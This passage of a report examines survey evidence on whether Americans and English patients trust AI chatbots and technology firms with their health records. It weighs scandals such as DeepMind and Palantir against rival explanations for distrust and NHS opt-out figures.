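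| Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, June | 3,488 adults | 34% | Not reported | 26% of health users not comfortable sharing |

KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 65% of people who had uploaded medical information to an AI tool were worried about its privacy, though only a quarter were very worried. About 8% of American adults have therefore given medical information to an AI tool despite worrying about its privacy. They would count as trusting if judged only by their behaviour, and as distrustful if judged only by their poll answers. They have probably decided that a quick explanation of a test result is worth a risk they cannot measure. Some had little alternative, since 19% of AI health users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI.

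Connecting a whole record is much rarer than uploading a page. AARP, which represents older Americans, ran its survey in mid-February, when only a small group from a waiting list could use OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, so the survey's 4% figure partly reflects who had access to such services. In the same survey, 21% said they were likely to connect records or apps in the future. An April survey by the company Tebra, cited in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, found that 34% of people who used ChatGPT for health had never uploaded health information, while 17% had uploaded blood results and 11% prescriptions.

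All these surveys came before OpenAI opened the service to American adults in July. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, but it did not say how many had connected a record. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether changes to OpenAI's privacy terms deterred anyone.

People are sometimes reluctant to share health information for reasons other than distrust of the company. When AARP asked older adults why they were uneasy, the most common answer, at 63%, was that they preferred a doctor to explain their health, while 61% feared that someone would share or sell their information without consent.

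Trust is also higher among people who use AI for health. KFF found that 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, against 18% of those who had not. Kikuchi and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that 60% of people excited about AI's spread used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those more concerned than excited. People who trust AI are more likely to try it, and people who try it and like the answer presumably trust it more, but a survey taken once cannot separate these two effects.

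### Did the scandals cause the distrust?

To show that a scandal reduced trust, researchers would need to ask the same question before and after it, and preferably compare people who had heard of it with similar people who had not. The Wellcome study was done before the Royal Free scandal, but nobody appears to have repeated its questions afterwards with a comparable sample.

Opt-out figures are a poor measure of trust. About 1.2 million people had opted out in May 2016 and 1.6 million by July 2018. Between those dates, newspapers covered the DeepMind deal and the ICO ruled against the hospital, but the government also closed care.data and replaced the opt-out form with a new national service, and either change could have affected the number. The count was still only about 1.65 million in May 2021, although Google had taken over DeepMind's NHS contracts in 2019. NHS Digital changed its counting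 method in 2020, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that the move to Google led patients to opt out.

The Palantir affair is a better test, because Understanding Patient Data had already polled people in July 2025 and in February and March 2026. Its third survey began on 14 May, three days after the *Financial Times* revealed the contractors' access to identifiable records. Confidence in data security was 52%, down from 58% the previous July. If the samples were of similar size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four points, so the fall is probably real.

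The fall in support is harder to attribute to Palantir. Between the second and third surveys, support for the NHS working with research organisations fell from 53% to 47%, and for its work with drug companies from 48% to 42%. The tracker shows no equivalent fall for technology companies. If the Palantir story had damaged trust in technology firms in particular, support for them should have fallen more than support for the other groups. However, it was already low, so it had less room to drop. Data breaches at UK Biobank had also been in the news, and 31% of respondents remembered stories about the organisation. The third survey took place before Byrne's statement, the ministers' apology and the two committees' reports.

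Understanding Patient Data also asked people whether news stories had changed their minds. A third remembered stories about Palantir. Of these, 35% said the stories had made them more supportive of using patient data, and 33% said they had not. In the same group, 41% said they were now more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said they were not. The organisation sees the gap between 41% and 29% as a sign that the coverage may have affected opt-outs.

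That reading needs caution. The 41% amounts to about 13% of all respondents, which across England would be millions of people, but some 60,000 opted out. People are also poor judges of what changed their minds, and those who already disliked Palantir were probably more likely to notice stories about it. Similarly, 43% of those who remembered the Biobank stories said they had become more supportive, which news of breaches seems unlikely to have caused. Many respondents may have been reporting the opinion they already held.

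General unease about AI is a serious rival explanation. Only 35% in the tracker supported doctors and nurses using AI tools, the same share as supported NHS partnerships with technology companies, though using these tools need not involve giving records to a developer. Scepticism is broader in the United States, where only 17% of the public in a 2024 Pew survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, although 44% expected one in medical care (The Next Web, 2026). Hospital scandals in London can hardly explain the American figures. The unease is also not wholly about companies, since 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in June 2026 that they would like more say over whether AI is used in their care.

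Politics is a second rival explanation for opt-outs. It is especially strong for Palantir, whose work for the American military and immigration services would have made it unpopular with some patients whatever it did with NHS records. Patients who opt out because they oppose that work are expressing a view about the company that better data protection would not change.

Media coverage is a different kind of explanation from these two, because it is a separate cause only when it misleads people, as the social media posts of 2020 did. Frith offered it as an alternative to anything the programme itself had done. But patients learned about the contractors' access from a newspaper because the NHS's published assessment had got it wrong, so that coverage informed them of a failure that had already happened.

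The clearest causal evidence is still from June 2021, when the opt-out rate nearly doubled in the month before a deadline after barely changing for a year. Something about the scheme caused the rise, but the announcement, the campaign and the deadline came together, so nobody can separate their effects. No evidence of similar quality exists for any AI developer.

### When distrust is reasonable

Evidence is mixed on whether better communication reduces distrust, though officials tend to treat distrust as a lack of understanding. Understanding Patient Data found that people who knew more about how the NHS uses data were not necessarily more supportive. *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection*, a study of care.data, quotes a GP in Lancashire whose patients were willing to join at first, thinking the scheme would help emergency doctors. They withdrew once the practice explained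 that people outside medicine could see their records and that drug companies could use them for research.

This is one GP's account, and it conflicts with the studies in which fuller information made people more willing to share. The results may differ because people learned different things. People are reassured to learn how a hospital protects records, but they have good reason to change their minds if they learn that the purpose is not the one they had assumed. A health service that counts only reassuring information as education will wrongly treat people who object to the purpose as uninformed.

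Patients also have reasons for caution that do not depend on any scandal. They cannot inspect a company's servers or remove their data from a trained model. They carry the risk of sharing their records, while most of the benefit goes to other people. *Data-driven research and healthcare* adds that firms such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon can become suppliers of essential infrastructure to the NHS as well as users of its data, which gives them power that a patient's consent to one project does not cover. When a company changes a promise, as Google did over DeepMind's separation and OpenAI did over training, it is reasonable to trust it less.

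The weakness of this defence is that distrust is often misdirected. A patient who opts out in anger at Palantir withdraws their data from university researchers who had no part in the offence, while the Federated Data Platform, which Palantir supplies, is unaffected. If England allowed people to object to a named company or purpose, they could base their objections more closely on the evidence, and opt-out figures would measure distrust much better than they do now.

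Some people trust protections that do not exist. In AARP's survey, 34% of older Americans believed that regulations will keep whatever they enter into an AI tool confidential if the tool describes itself as "HIPAA compliant".
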